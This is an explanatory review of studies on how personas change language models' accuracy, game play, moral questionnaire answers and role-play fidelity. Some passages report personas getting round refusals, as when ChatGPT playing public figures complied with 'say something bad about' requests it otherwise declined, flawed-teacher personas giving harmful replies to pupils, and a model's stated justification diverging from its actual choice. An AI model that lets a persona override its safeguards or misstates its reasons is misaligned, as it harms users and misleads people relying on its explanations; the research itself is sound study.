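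### Better marks for style, worse marks for facts

Reports that expert personas help with some tasks but hurt with factual ones come from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, by Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026). They tested six fairly small models with twelve personas, of which eight were experts in a type of task and four were general characters, such as a critic or a safety monitor. Besides MMLU, they used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests in eight categories, and a second language model scored each reply from 1 to 10. They also measured how often the models refused harmful requests.

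The changes below come from giving three of the models an expert persona that matches the task.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Role-play | +0.10 | −1.55 | +1.08 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | −1.55 | +0.50 |
| Extracting information | +0.20 | −2.73 | +1.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 | −0.95 | +0.47 |
| Mathematics | −0.15 | −2.95 | −0.17 |
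| Coding | −0.65 | −1.65 | −1.15 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.65 | −0.33 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 71.7% → 69.0% | 59.8% → 58.4% | 68.4% → 46.3% |
| Harmful requests refused | 60.3% → 67.3% | 85.5% → 87.4% | 52.9% → 62.0% |

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by when a model learns each skill. It learns facts in pre-training, and tone, format and refusals in post-training. A persona prompt is one more instruction, so it might strengthen the skills from post-training and distract the model from recalling facts. Longer personas had larger effects, which fits this explanation. In one comparison on MMLU, the model scored 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. A long safety-monitor persona also raised refusals on one test of harmful requests by 17.7 percentage points, twice as much as a short one did.

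One of their examples of a loss in mathematics is a question about the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly counts one lower outcome out of 36 and answers 35/36. When prompted to act as a mathematics expert, it counts nine lower outcomes.

The losses were more consistent across models than the gains. Scores for mathematics, coding, humanities and MMLU fell on all three models, and refusals rose on all three. Only Qwen showed the improvement in five of the eight categories that the paper highlights. Mistral got worse in all eight, including writing and role-play, where a persona ought to help most. Some of the smaller differences mean little because many of the scores have an uncertainty of around half a point.

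Llama's score on the social-science questions in MMLU fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Forgetting the facts should not push a score below chance, so perhaps Llama often refused, or answered in a form that the marking program couldn't read. Personas picked without regard to the subject lowered Llama's overall MMLU score nearly as much as personas matched to it, so the kind of expertise hardly mattered.

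The marks for style depend on which model gives them. Hu and colleagues say the science persona adds no knowledge but produces a structured format that the marking model scores higher. A city official who asks a "structural engineer" persona about the cracked tunnel may therefore get a better organised report without any improvement in the engineering.

In the table, personas made writing worse on two of the three models and improved reasoning on two. These results don't support the simple rule that Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Where Persona Prompting Works And When It Backfires* drew from the paper, that personas help with creating content and hurt with analysis. The researchers trained a small switch that turns on persona-like behaviour only for requests where it had helped before, rather than proposing a rule by subject. On Qwen, the switch turned on for about 6% of the MMLU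 questions and about three quarters of the harmful requests, and the MMLU score stayed at 71.7%.

All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the commercial models in *Playing Pretend* are no longer the strongest available. Larger models' scores may drop less, but nothing in these studies suggests that a title gives a model new knowledge.

### Chess moves under four personas

A factual question has one right answer, so a persona that changes the answer usually makes it worse. But many decisions allow more than one good choice. In some chess positions, for example, a cautious player and a bold one can reasonably prefer different moves.

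*Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used chess to test whether a persona changes a model's decisions or only its explanations. The researchers asked a model for a move in each of 199 positions under four prompts: a neutral one, an aggressive player, a defensive player and a beginner who cares about material, meaning the pieces each side has left. This took about 800 calls. They used separate positions because an early mistake in a full game changes every later decision. A program listed the legal moves, and a simple chess engine that searches four moves ahead rated the model's choice.

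The strict surface reading is wrong here as well, because the personas changed the model's moves. The model chose the same move as it did under the neutral prompt in 26.0% of cases with the aggressive persona, 17.0% with the defensive one and 29.5% with the beginner.

Some of the disagreement may come from chance, since two runs of the neutral prompt might also produce different moves. But chance doesn't explain why the personas also differed in style and quality of play. The aggressive persona scored highest on the measure of attack but played less accurately than the neutral prompt. The defensive persona played best, with 98.5% legal moves and 70.5% that the engine classed as best or good.

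The defensive persona scored better at chess, although it was not told to play better. Looking for threats to one's own pieces may make a model check the position more carefully. The scoring may also favour caution, because an engine that looks only four moves ahead counts a sacrifice as a loss if the attack succeeds after that. In either case, a persona's name was a poor predictor of the quality of its decisions.

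### PERIL: from a character to a set of rules

Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, used PERIL, their version of the world-conquest game Risk. Players place armies on a map, attack their neighbours and move troops, and a player wins by occupying every region.

Before the game in this experiment, the model gives each rule in a list a weight between 0 and 100, with 5 as the default. One rule is to attack if your army is at least twice the size of the defender's. Another is to place units next to the player who owns the most regions. During the game, a program lists the allowed moves, scores each one using the weights, and picks one at random, favoring moves with higher scores. The persona can therefore affect the game only through the weights.

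The researchers drew 175,000 short descriptions from a large collection of invented personas. GPT-4o-mini rated each one on five features, including strategic thinking, military experience and risk-taking. The researchers then picked 50 personas whose ratings differed as much as possible, and had four models turn each persona into weights in two ways.

In the direct method, the model reads the rules of the game and the list and writes down a weight for each rule in character. In the other method, the model answers a personality questionnaire in character and never sees the list. One item reads "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions". If the persona says this is very true, every rule that favours weak opponents and quiet areas gains 2 points and every rule that favours the opposite loses 2. A formula then converts the points into weights:

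$$w(H) = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\; \lambda\,\dfrac{r(H)}{5} + 5\right) & \text{if } r(H) \le 0 \\[2ex] \min\left(100,\; 95\,\lambda\, r(H) + 5\right) & \text{if } r(H) > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $H$ is a rule, $r(H)$ is the points it received divided by the most it could have received, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, which the researchers set to 0.5. A rule with no points keeps the default weight of 5, one with half the possible points gets 28.75, and one with all of them gets 52.5. As printed, the formula makes a persona's agreement count for much more than its rejection, since a rule that the persona rejects completely still has a weight of 4.9.

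The 50 personas played each other in runs of 1,225 two-player games, and a rating system like the one used in chess ranked them. With the questionnaire, personas rated as more strategic thinkers tended to win. For GPT-4, the correlation between that strategy rating and success was 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in the other. With the direct method, it was close to zero, at 0.08 and 0.05. The questionnaire had the same advantage with Llama 4. The results for Llama 3 were weaker.

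In one questionnaire run, the top-ranked personas were a geopolitical strategist, a government planning agency, a college football player, a retired intelligence officer and, more surprisingly, a person afraid of throwing things away. A struggling school student and a child laughing at a street performer ranked last.

The direct method is quite hard for the model, which has to estimate how much a retired intelligence officer would care about placing a unit on the boundary of a zone, put a number on it, and do so consistently for dozens of rules. Licato and colleagues found that the weights from this method varied little between personas. With the questionnaire, the model only has to describe what sort of person the character is, which it can do from ordinary text. The scoring key then turns each answer into several weights at once, which spreads a trait such as caution evenly over placing,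 attacking and moving troops.

However, people designed the scoring key. GPT-4 drafted the questionnaire and the researchers edited it by hand, so somebody who understood the game decided what a taste for "peripheral regions" means on the map. The experiment shows that a character's traits can affect decisions once such a key exists, but not that the model could have written the key while playing the character.

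The rankings were also unstable. The final rankings from two questionnaire runs with the same personas had a correlation of only 0.28, compared with 0.52 for the two direct runs. It is therefore safer to conclude that strategic personas did better as a group than that the strategist is a better player than the football fan. The tournament also had no player without a persona, so we can't tell whether any persona did better than the default assistant would have.

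### Split or steal

The split-or-steal game is closer to ethics than chess or PERIL because players can make promises and exploit each other's trust. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had persona-prompted models play it against a "virtual human", GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt and no persona. In each round, both players speak and then secretly choose to split or steal.

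| | Partner splits | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Player splits** | 3 points each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player steals** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 point each |

Stealing earns a player more points than splitting in any single round, whatever the partner does. But over 15 rounds, two players who always split earn 45 points each, while two who always steal earn 15 each.

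The study used 20 invented Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a few sentences of background. For example, Miguel, a history student, refuses to take advantage of anyone even if he loses by it, while Pedro sells cars on commission and thinks about his own financial gain. Each character played one game on each of four small models at each of two conversation temperatures, for a total of 160 games and 2,400 rounds. The decisions used a temperature of zero, so chance had little effect on them.

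Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one player exploited the other in fewer than 11%. As expected, trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most, and self-interested ones stole more often. The characters that Leon and colleagues class as "analytical" had the lowest rate of mutual splitting, but that group had only two members, a detached rationalist and a gambler.

The results depended heavily on the model. Phi4 and Ministral chose to split the money in every round of most games, whatever the temperature. A quarter of the characters were included to be selfish or suspicious, so many of them must have shared the money on these two models. The two Gemma models varied much more. In some games they retaliated after a theft, and in others they stopped cooperating for good. The same character, such as the car salesman, can therefore be generous on one model and unreliable on another.

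The conversation gave some hint of the choice. Talk of friendship was associated with splitting, and talk of revenge with both players stealing. When a persona stole from a partner who had split, revenge was less prominent, and the talk was sometimes about money or practical needs.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Nobody gave the virtual human a strategy, so it may have caused some of the cooperation. The Ministral characters often announced their decision at the end of their turn, so the partner knew it in advance. All the games were in Portuguese, and other researchers have found that the language of the prompt affects how much models cooperate. The points also had no value. Lönnqvist and colleagues found in 2011 that people's personalities predicted their choices in a similar game only when they played for real money, so a game without stakes may be a poor way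 to study personality.

Sakai and colleagues tested single traits instead of whole characters. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 personalities based on the Big Five and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, a game with the same structure as split or steal. According to Leon and colleagues, agreeableness increased cooperation in all three models, which could leave an agreeable model open to exploitation. PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* reports that the other traits had a limited effect. Being agreeable nearly means being cooperative, while being open or extraverted doesn't clearly imply a choice about whether to steal.

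### When a persona reaches the choice

This suggests that a persona affects decisions when its prompt says something definite about the options. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) supports this with positions from the board game Ludo, in which players race their pieces home and can send an opponent's piece back to the start. Instructions such as "play aggressively" or "play cautiously" had weak and unreliable effects. On a measure of how well the moves fitted the instruction, most combinations of model and persona scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The "greedy" persona worked best overall, probably because its prompt gave a goal, advancing towards home, while the others described only a style of play.

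An instruction without a definite goal can backfire. One of the models, Haiku, captured an opponent's piece in 66% of the positions where it had to choose between a capture and safety. When told to "play safely", it captured a piece in 88%. Perhaps it treated captures as safe because they remove a threat. If so, it followed the instruction, but not in the sense the writer intended, and asking it whether it was being cautious would not have revealed the problem.

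A named character leaves even more to interpretation. "You are a starship captain" doesn't mention tunnels, so the model has to infer what the captain would decide about the tunnel tonight. PERIL defined these implications for its personas with a scoring key. A city official could also define them, by adding that this captain never keeps a damaged structure open to spare people inconvenience. The persona would then probably recommend closing the tunnel, but it would be following the official's rule, and the default assistant might make the same recommendation if given the rule without the captain. Comparing answers to the rule with and without the captain would show what the captain contributes.

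The model's inclinations also affect how it plays. Phi4 mostly did not play selfishly, even when the prompt described a selfish man. A persona probably has the most influence where the default assistant has no strong preference, as in a chess position with several decent moves. A persona experiment on a single model may therefore measure that model's habits as much as the character's.

A persona's explanation doesn't reveal whether the persona affected the choice. *Persona Vectors in Games* used steering to make models more altruistic or more forgiving in classic economic games. Both the choices and the justifications shifted, but sometimes a model's justification no longer matched its choice. The researchers could see this because the games recorded every move. An official who asks a persona about a tunnel usually has only the explanation to judge by.

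## Moral questionnaires and dilemmas answered in character

Researchers can check whether different personas answer moral questions differently, and whether one persona gives the same answer twice. They can't grade these answers as they grade a persona's chess moves, because moral questions have no answer key. For these checks, they mostly use short dilemmas with a few options and questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people.

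### The questionnaire and the personas

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology, is based on the assumption that people judge right and wrong by five kinds of concern, or foundations: harm and care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. For half of its 30 questions, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments, such as whether somebody suffered emotionally. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". The score for each foundation is the average rating over its questions, from 0 to 5.

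Costa and colleagues gave this questionnaire to 15 models from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama families. They asked one question at a time, so that no answer could influence the next, and repeated each question ten times for each of 100 personas, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. The model had to give the number before explaining it, so the explanation could not affect the rating unless the model had worked it out in a hidden step before replying.

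The hundred personas came from a large collection of generated descriptions, and most are a single sentence long. They include a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, a factory worker fighting for compensation after an injury, and a skeptical pastor who disagrees with a neighbouring preacher. Only one is a named individual, an academic whose posts the description lists. The others are invented, so they have no recorded views to compare with the answers. The experiment can therefore show that a persona changed the ratings, but not whether the new ratings match what that person would have given.

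### Robustness and susceptibility

The ten repeats let Costa and colleagues separate two things that a single answer mixes up. Moral robustness, R, is how steady the ratings are when the same persona gets the same question again:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}||\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of personas, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of questions, and $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of persona $p$'s repeated ratings on question $q$, which measures how far those ratings typically lie from their average. When ratings vary more between repeats, $\bar\sigma$ is larger and R is smaller.

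Moral susceptibility, S, is how much the ratings differ from one persona to another:

$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q}\tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p}\left(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu_{pq}$ is persona $p$'s average rating on question $q$, and $\bar\mu_q$ is the average of those averages over all personas.

Suppose two personas each answer the same question three times. Persona A rates it 5, 5 and 4, and persona B rates it 1, 2 and 1. Their averages are 4.67 and 1.33, each 1.67 from the midpoint of 3, so S is about 1.67. Each persona's ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.58 (for repeats, the formula divides by one less than their number), so R is 1/0.58, or about 1.73. If both personas had answered 5, 5 and 4, R would still be 1.73, but S would be zero. A model can therefore give the same answer every time while ignoring its personas,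 or follow them closely on average while its answers vary between attempts.

### Fifteen models compared

The exact values for eight of the models give an idea of the range.

| Model | Robustness R | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.70 | 0.751 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.73 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.48 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.86 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.96 | 1.043 |
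| Llama 4 Scout | 4.59 | 0.667 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.33 | 0.915 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.27 | 0.698 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3, while the most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only about 1.6 times as susceptible as the least susceptible one. Costa and colleagues name Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another. GPT-4o Mini's value is 0.004 lower, but that difference is too small to rank the two models, given standard errors of 0.039 and 0.028.

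The 33-fold gap reflects a small absolute difference, because R is one divided by a small number. DeepSeek V3's ratings have an average standard deviation of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 5, roughly what would result if one of the ten answers to nearly every question differed from the rest by a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average is 0.009, as if this happened on about three questions in a hundred. Even DeepSeek V3's ratings vary less between repeats than between personas.

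All of these results come from runs at a temperature of 0.1. Robustness falls quickly as the temperature rises, while susceptibility changes more moderately. An official who runs a captain persona at a higher temperature will probably get less steady advice than in these runs.

Robustness depends heavily on the model's family. Both Claude models score above 90, the Gemini and GPT models score between about 10 and 28, and every DeepSeek, Grok and Llama model scores below 5. On a logarithmic scale, family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness. Family accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, but sorting the 15 models into six random groups would account for about 36% on average, and the researchers could not rule out chance in their own test. Robustness and susceptibility are almost uncorrelated across the models (−0.03).

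Costa and colleagues infer from this that robustness depends mainly on post-training, because developers differ most in how they post-train and model size made no systematic difference. They infer that susceptibility depends mainly on pre-training, because all the developers train on much the same kind of text. They also conjecture that Claude is steady because of constitutional AI, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises its own answers against a set of written principles.

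The inference is plausible but indirect. Models from one company share pre-training data and post-training methods, so a difference between companies could come from either. All 15 models had been through both stages. The obvious test would be to give the questionnaire to the same model before and after post-training. Minder and colleagues came closer to this by training small models from scratch with value comments placed early or late in pre-training, but they measured other things. It is also unclear how much of R is specific to moral questions. Post-training might make a model surer of its next token on any subject, in which case Claude would rate films or restaurants just as steadily.

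The last column averages each foundation's susceptibility over all 15 models. These averages are more informative about what the personas changed.

| Foundation | No persona | Christmas traditionalist | Football ultra | Cautious statistician | Average S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and care | 4.11 | 4.20 | 4.12 | 2.91 | 0.63 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.61 | 4.66 | 3.51 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 3.96 | 4.74 | 1.63 | 0.89 |
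| Authority | 2.55 | 4.58 | 3.18 | 1.64 | 0.86 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 4.40 | 3.03 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Costa and colleagues chose these three personas because they shift the scores so strongly, but the descriptions contain little that would explain the shifts. The traditionalist's description says only that he firmly believes people should celebrate Christmas only in December, yet the models gave him high scores for authority and purity. The statistician is described only as wary of misreading a certain kind of data analysis, yet the models' answers for him show less concern about suffering than the default assistant's do. The models are evidently filling in the rest from stereotypes, and the one they use for the statistician is unfair to real statisticians.

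### Values that stay where they were

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave the same questionnaire, and another about personal values, to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They built personas by drawing attributes at random from the categories of a large international survey. One persona was a divorced Black Muslim farm owner, born in Macao and living in Italy, with a very high income and no schooling beyond early childhood. Each model answered each questionnaire as 200 such personas.

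On average, about 60% of the personas chose the same answer to a question from six options, and on some questions more than 95% did. Lee and colleagues call this inertia. It was strongest on questions about harm and fairness. More than 90% of the personas that Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o played strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Only about half strongly agreed that children need to learn respect for authority.

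Lee and colleagues also drew three random sets of 200 personas and found that the models' answers correlated at about 0.99 across the sets. This is weaker evidence than it looks for their view that the skew is deeply rooted in the models, because three random samples of 200 people from the same population would also give nearly the same averages, even if the people in each sample disagreed sharply. The finding that the variance shrinks as more role-plays go into the average has the same weakness. The 60% figure is better evidence, but it lacks a human comparison, and most people probably do think it is very bad to hurt a defenceless animal, whatever their income or religion.

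The two results are compatible. Suppose that 60 of 100 personas rate a question 5, another 25 rate it 4, and 15 rate it 3. Sixty per cent have converged on one answer, as in Lee and colleagues, yet the standard deviation between personas is 0.74, close to the average susceptibility of 0.78 that Costa and colleagues found. Personas change the answers, but the answers still cluster around the model's usual one. Where the default assistant gives a strong answer, as it does on fairness, few personas answer very differently. Their answers on purity vary more. The scale explains part of this difference, because a score of 4.41 can hardly rise when the maximum is 5, but it could fall a long way and mostly doesn't.

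The two studies also describe their personas differently. Lee and colleagues gave theirs an age, an income and a marital status, which imply little about their moral views. Many of the personas in the other study have a stated attitude, such as skepticism, loyalty to a team or deep religious faith. This fits the results from Ludo and PERIL, where personas made more difference when they had some connection to the options on the board.

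If the same is true of the starship captain, a model playing him might give more weight to the chain of command and still put the ambulance crews' lives first. The captain's answer about the tunnel could then match the default assistant's, even though their questionnaire answers differ.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

Lee and colleagues caution that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not reflect what it does in a real application. Dilemmas are slightly closer to real use because the model has to make a choice. Personas also affect whom models blame in everyday disputes, as discussed further under persona panels.

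The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everybody. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 scenarios of this kind to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. They used 14 one-line personas in seven opposed pairs, such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person". For each persona they calculated nine numbers between −1 and 1, which describe how strongly the choices favour the young over the old, pedestrians over passengers, people of high status over people of low status, and so on. The distance between two opposed personas is then

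$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(a_i - b_i\right)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two personas' numbers for feature $i$. If the personas differ only in how much they favour high status, by 0.4, the distance is 0.4. The researchers worked out the same distances for groups of people in the original experiment.

| Opposed pair | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
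| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Western and Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Less and more education | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Not religious and very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Higher and lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that models' decisions differ more between personas than people's decisions differ from one another. For GPT-4o this is true of politics, education, religion and income, but age, gender and culture separate real people more than they separate its personas. Age matters most among people and politics rather little, while in GPT-4o politics matters most and age hardly at all. The model's error seems to lie as much in which traits matter as in how much its decisions vary. Perhaps people write far more online about how conservatives and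 progressives disagree than about how a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would steer a car.

Personas reversed some choices. GPT-4o tended to spare people of higher social status both without a persona and with the conservative one, but with the progressive persona it preferred people of lower status. No group of people in the original data reversed a preference like this. The persona clearly changed the decision as well as the wording, but it did not make the model a better stand-in for the group it named. GPT-4o's progressive persona was at a distance of 1.16 from real progressives, whereas GPT-4o without a persona was 0.85 from people in general. GPT-3.5's personas did better, with 13 of 14 closer to their groups than the model without a persona was to people overall.

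The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The original participants placed themselves on a sliding scale between conservative and progressive, and many chose the middle. A prompt that says "a conservative person" excludes moderates, so a model might reasonably produce a wider gap between the personas. The prompt also tells the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which is an odd instruction for a question of values.

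Llama 2's column deserves little weight. The model gave a valid answer 93% of the time without a persona, but only 7% of the time as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. In the remaining cases it refused or did not clearly pick an option. The large distances for those pairs come from the few scenarios it answered.

### A past that has nothing to do with the choice

A persona's backstory might affect its choices even when the backstory is irrelevant to them. Psychologists have found that people's past conduct can influence what they do next. Some behave consistently, some feel that a good deed has earned them a selfish one, and some try to make up for a bad one. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, September 2026) tested whether a description of past conduct has similar effects on a model.

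In one prompt, the model plays Alex, whose utility company has credited him with €30 by mistake. He can return all of it, half of it or none. The question follows a one-line record of something Alex did last week, which is morally good, bad or neutral and unrelated to the money. Here the neutral record is "having an opinion". The researchers combined 120 sets of three past deeds with 120 decisions about helping, fairness, honesty and duty. They measured the probability that each model gave to each option, and rotated the option letters so that a bias toward the letter A would not distort the result. All eight models were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

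A good past deed made the good choice more likely. The rise was statistically significant in five of the eight models, though in most of these it was only 2 to 4 percentage points. It was largest in Gemma 2 9B, at 9.7 points above the neutral record. Bad deeds had less effect, and the change in probability was not clearly different from zero in any model. Ministral 8B leaned slightly towards the good option after bad deeds too, which in a person would look like making amends, but the effect was too small to be sure of.

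Another person's good deed can also lead a model playing Alex to make the good choice more often. When La Cava and Tagarelli credited the deed to somebody with a different name, the effect shrank in four models, but three still made the good choice more often than after a neutral record. In Gemma 2 9B, Alex's own good deed multiplied the odds of the good choice by about 2.8 on average, and another person's by about 1.8. A pleasant event with no moral content multiplied them by 1.5. So only part of the effect depends on the model treating the deed as a fact about the character it plays. The rest seems to come from having something pleasant in the prompt.

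This matters for anyone who writes a detailed persona. Jean Valjean's story includes a theft and years of charity, and a prompt that describes the charity at length might make a model more generous in decisions where that charity is irrelevant. A reader could easily mistake this for a faithful portrayal. However, the experiment used a one-line record, and nobody has shown that the effect grows in proportion over a 5,000-token biography. Listing more good deeds in the prompt, up to three, generally increased the effect, but by very different amounts in different models.

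The researchers also left the neutral record in place and steered the models with a vector computed from the difference between prompts with good and neutral deeds. At a moderate strength, adding the vector raised the probability of the good choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4 points. In seven of the eight models, adding the vector raised the probability more than the good deed itself had. Apparently, the models could have responded more strongly to Alex's past than they did when they only read about it.

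### Models in the role of a teacher

An occupation brings duties with it, so it might change moral answers more than age or income does. In *EMNLP* ("Educator-role Moral and Normative Large Language Models Profiling"), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with a single line telling them to play a teacher and stay in that role.

The models first filled in two personality questionnaires, and Jiang and colleagues compared the results with those of 100 working teachers. The models described themselves as more honest, more modest and less emotional than the teachers did. Their profiles were also more extreme, with higher high scores and lower low scores, while the teachers' were moderate throughout. The models played an ideal teacher, but the default assistant could also fairly be described as calm, honest and modest. Because the study did not run the same models without the role,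 one can't tell whether the role affected their answers.

The models then answered 88 dilemmas from school life in their own words. These included conflicts between keeping a pupil's confidence and following the school's rules, or between loyalty to a colleague and the school's standards. Nine experts voted on which of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's three levels of moral reasoning each answer showed. At level 1 people think about punishment and their own interest, at level 2 about rules and what others expect, and at level 3 about general principles. The models did better on conflicts over fair treatment than on those that called for emotional understanding, such as the ones about confidentiality.

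The language of the dilemma could matter more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.00 in English, where the experts put essentially every answer at the level of rules, and 2.93 in Chinese. Two of the three older Qwen models made similar jumps, while GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower in Chinese. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural norms in the training data. That may be right, but the third Qwen model, from the same developer, hardly changed. Another model's published scores are identical in both languages in all five categories, which looks like a copying error. It is safer to conclude only that a teacher persona's level of moral reasoning can change with the language. Kohlberg's levels also describe the reasons a model gives, so two teachers at different levels may reach the same decision.

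In the last experiment, the prompt described a teacher with a flaw, such as laziness, incompetence or a habit of insulting pupils, and a pupil then asked for help. The experts judged between 13% and 92% of the replies harmful, depending on the model. Qwen3-235B gave harmful replies 68% of the time without a reasoning step and 89% with one. Jiang and colleagues see this as a conflict between capability and safety. A model that reasons about its role probably plays it more thoroughly, even when the role is a bad teacher. The models had played an idealised teacher when given the ordinary prompt, so they needed the prompt to describe the flaws before they would play a much less ideal one.

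### Historical figures and toxic language

Nearly all the personas so far are invented or anonymous people. One of the earliest large experiments, from the spring of 2023, is an exception, though it looked at abusive language instead of moral opinions. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave the version of ChatGPT then available 90 personas, of which 69 were historical or public figures, from dictators to journalists and athletes. The system prompt told it to speak exactly like the person, copying their style and choice of words. The researchers then asked for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and a separate program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity (roughly, how rude or hateful it was).

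| Persona | Toxicity | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Politicians from democracies | 0.18 | 59% |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The figures are the source of the claim that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic. Most of the requests had the form "Say something bad about" a given subject, so the model was told to be unpleasant. For each persona and subject, Deshpande and colleagues sampled five replies and counted only the worst. The gap was much smaller when the model only had to finish a sentence someone else had started, with dictators scoring 0.16 and the model without a persona 0.09. The model is also long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current one would behave.

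The last column is more relevant to what a persona changes. The default assistant refused to say something bad in most cases, while a businessperson persona complied about half the time, though its replies were hardly ruder. As in the persona attacks that Lu and colleagues tried, the persona changed whether the model complied, even though the prompt asked only for an imitation of style.

The scores are not evidence about the figures themselves. Speaking as Steve Jobs, the model calls the European Union a bureaucratic nightmare run by people who want to line their own pockets. Speaking as Muhammad Ali, it mocks an entire profession as clowns. Deshpande and colleagues did not compare any of the replies with what Jobs or Ali had actually said. They warn that such output could defame the people it imitates, and they found that the model's opinion of a figure strongly influenced how toxic the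 imitation was.

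## How faithfully models play fictional characters and historical moral teachers

Fidelity is how closely a portrayal matches the character's known traits, views and choices. Measuring it requires comparing the portrayal with a record of the character. The toxicity experiment did not measure fidelity. Fictional characters are the easiest to start with, because any reader can look up what they did.

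### Heroes, egoists and villains

In November 2025, Yi and colleagues published Moral RolePlay, a test with 800 characters from 325 fictional scenes. It includes 200 characters at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's name, profile and scene, and continued the scene in character.

| Level | Kind of character | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
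| 2 | Good people with flaws | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, a cruel boy king | 2.62 |

Language models did the scoring. They listed each lapse from the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5, and a formula turned the lapses into a score:

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

Here $D$ is the total severity of the lapses, $D_m$ is the severity of the worst one, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. In one scene, a fairy queen called Maeve, who gets what she wants through charm and deceit, tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. The model glm-4.6 kept her scheming, with one lapse of severity 4. Claude Opus 4.1 had her snarl at the rival and give away an important secret, which counted as lapses of severity 3 and 5. If both Maeves speak six times, the first scores 3.5 and the second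 1.4. A flawless performance scores at least 5, so the average of 3.21 for paragons means that even their portrayals included some serious lapses.

Fidelity fell most between the flawed heroes and the egoists, by 0.43, and by only another 0.09 between the egoists and the villains. Selfishness is apparently harder for the models to portray than evil. The first drop ranged from 0.24 for one DeepSeek model to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. It was about the same whether the prompt said "You are" or "You are playing" the character, and letting the model reason first did not help.

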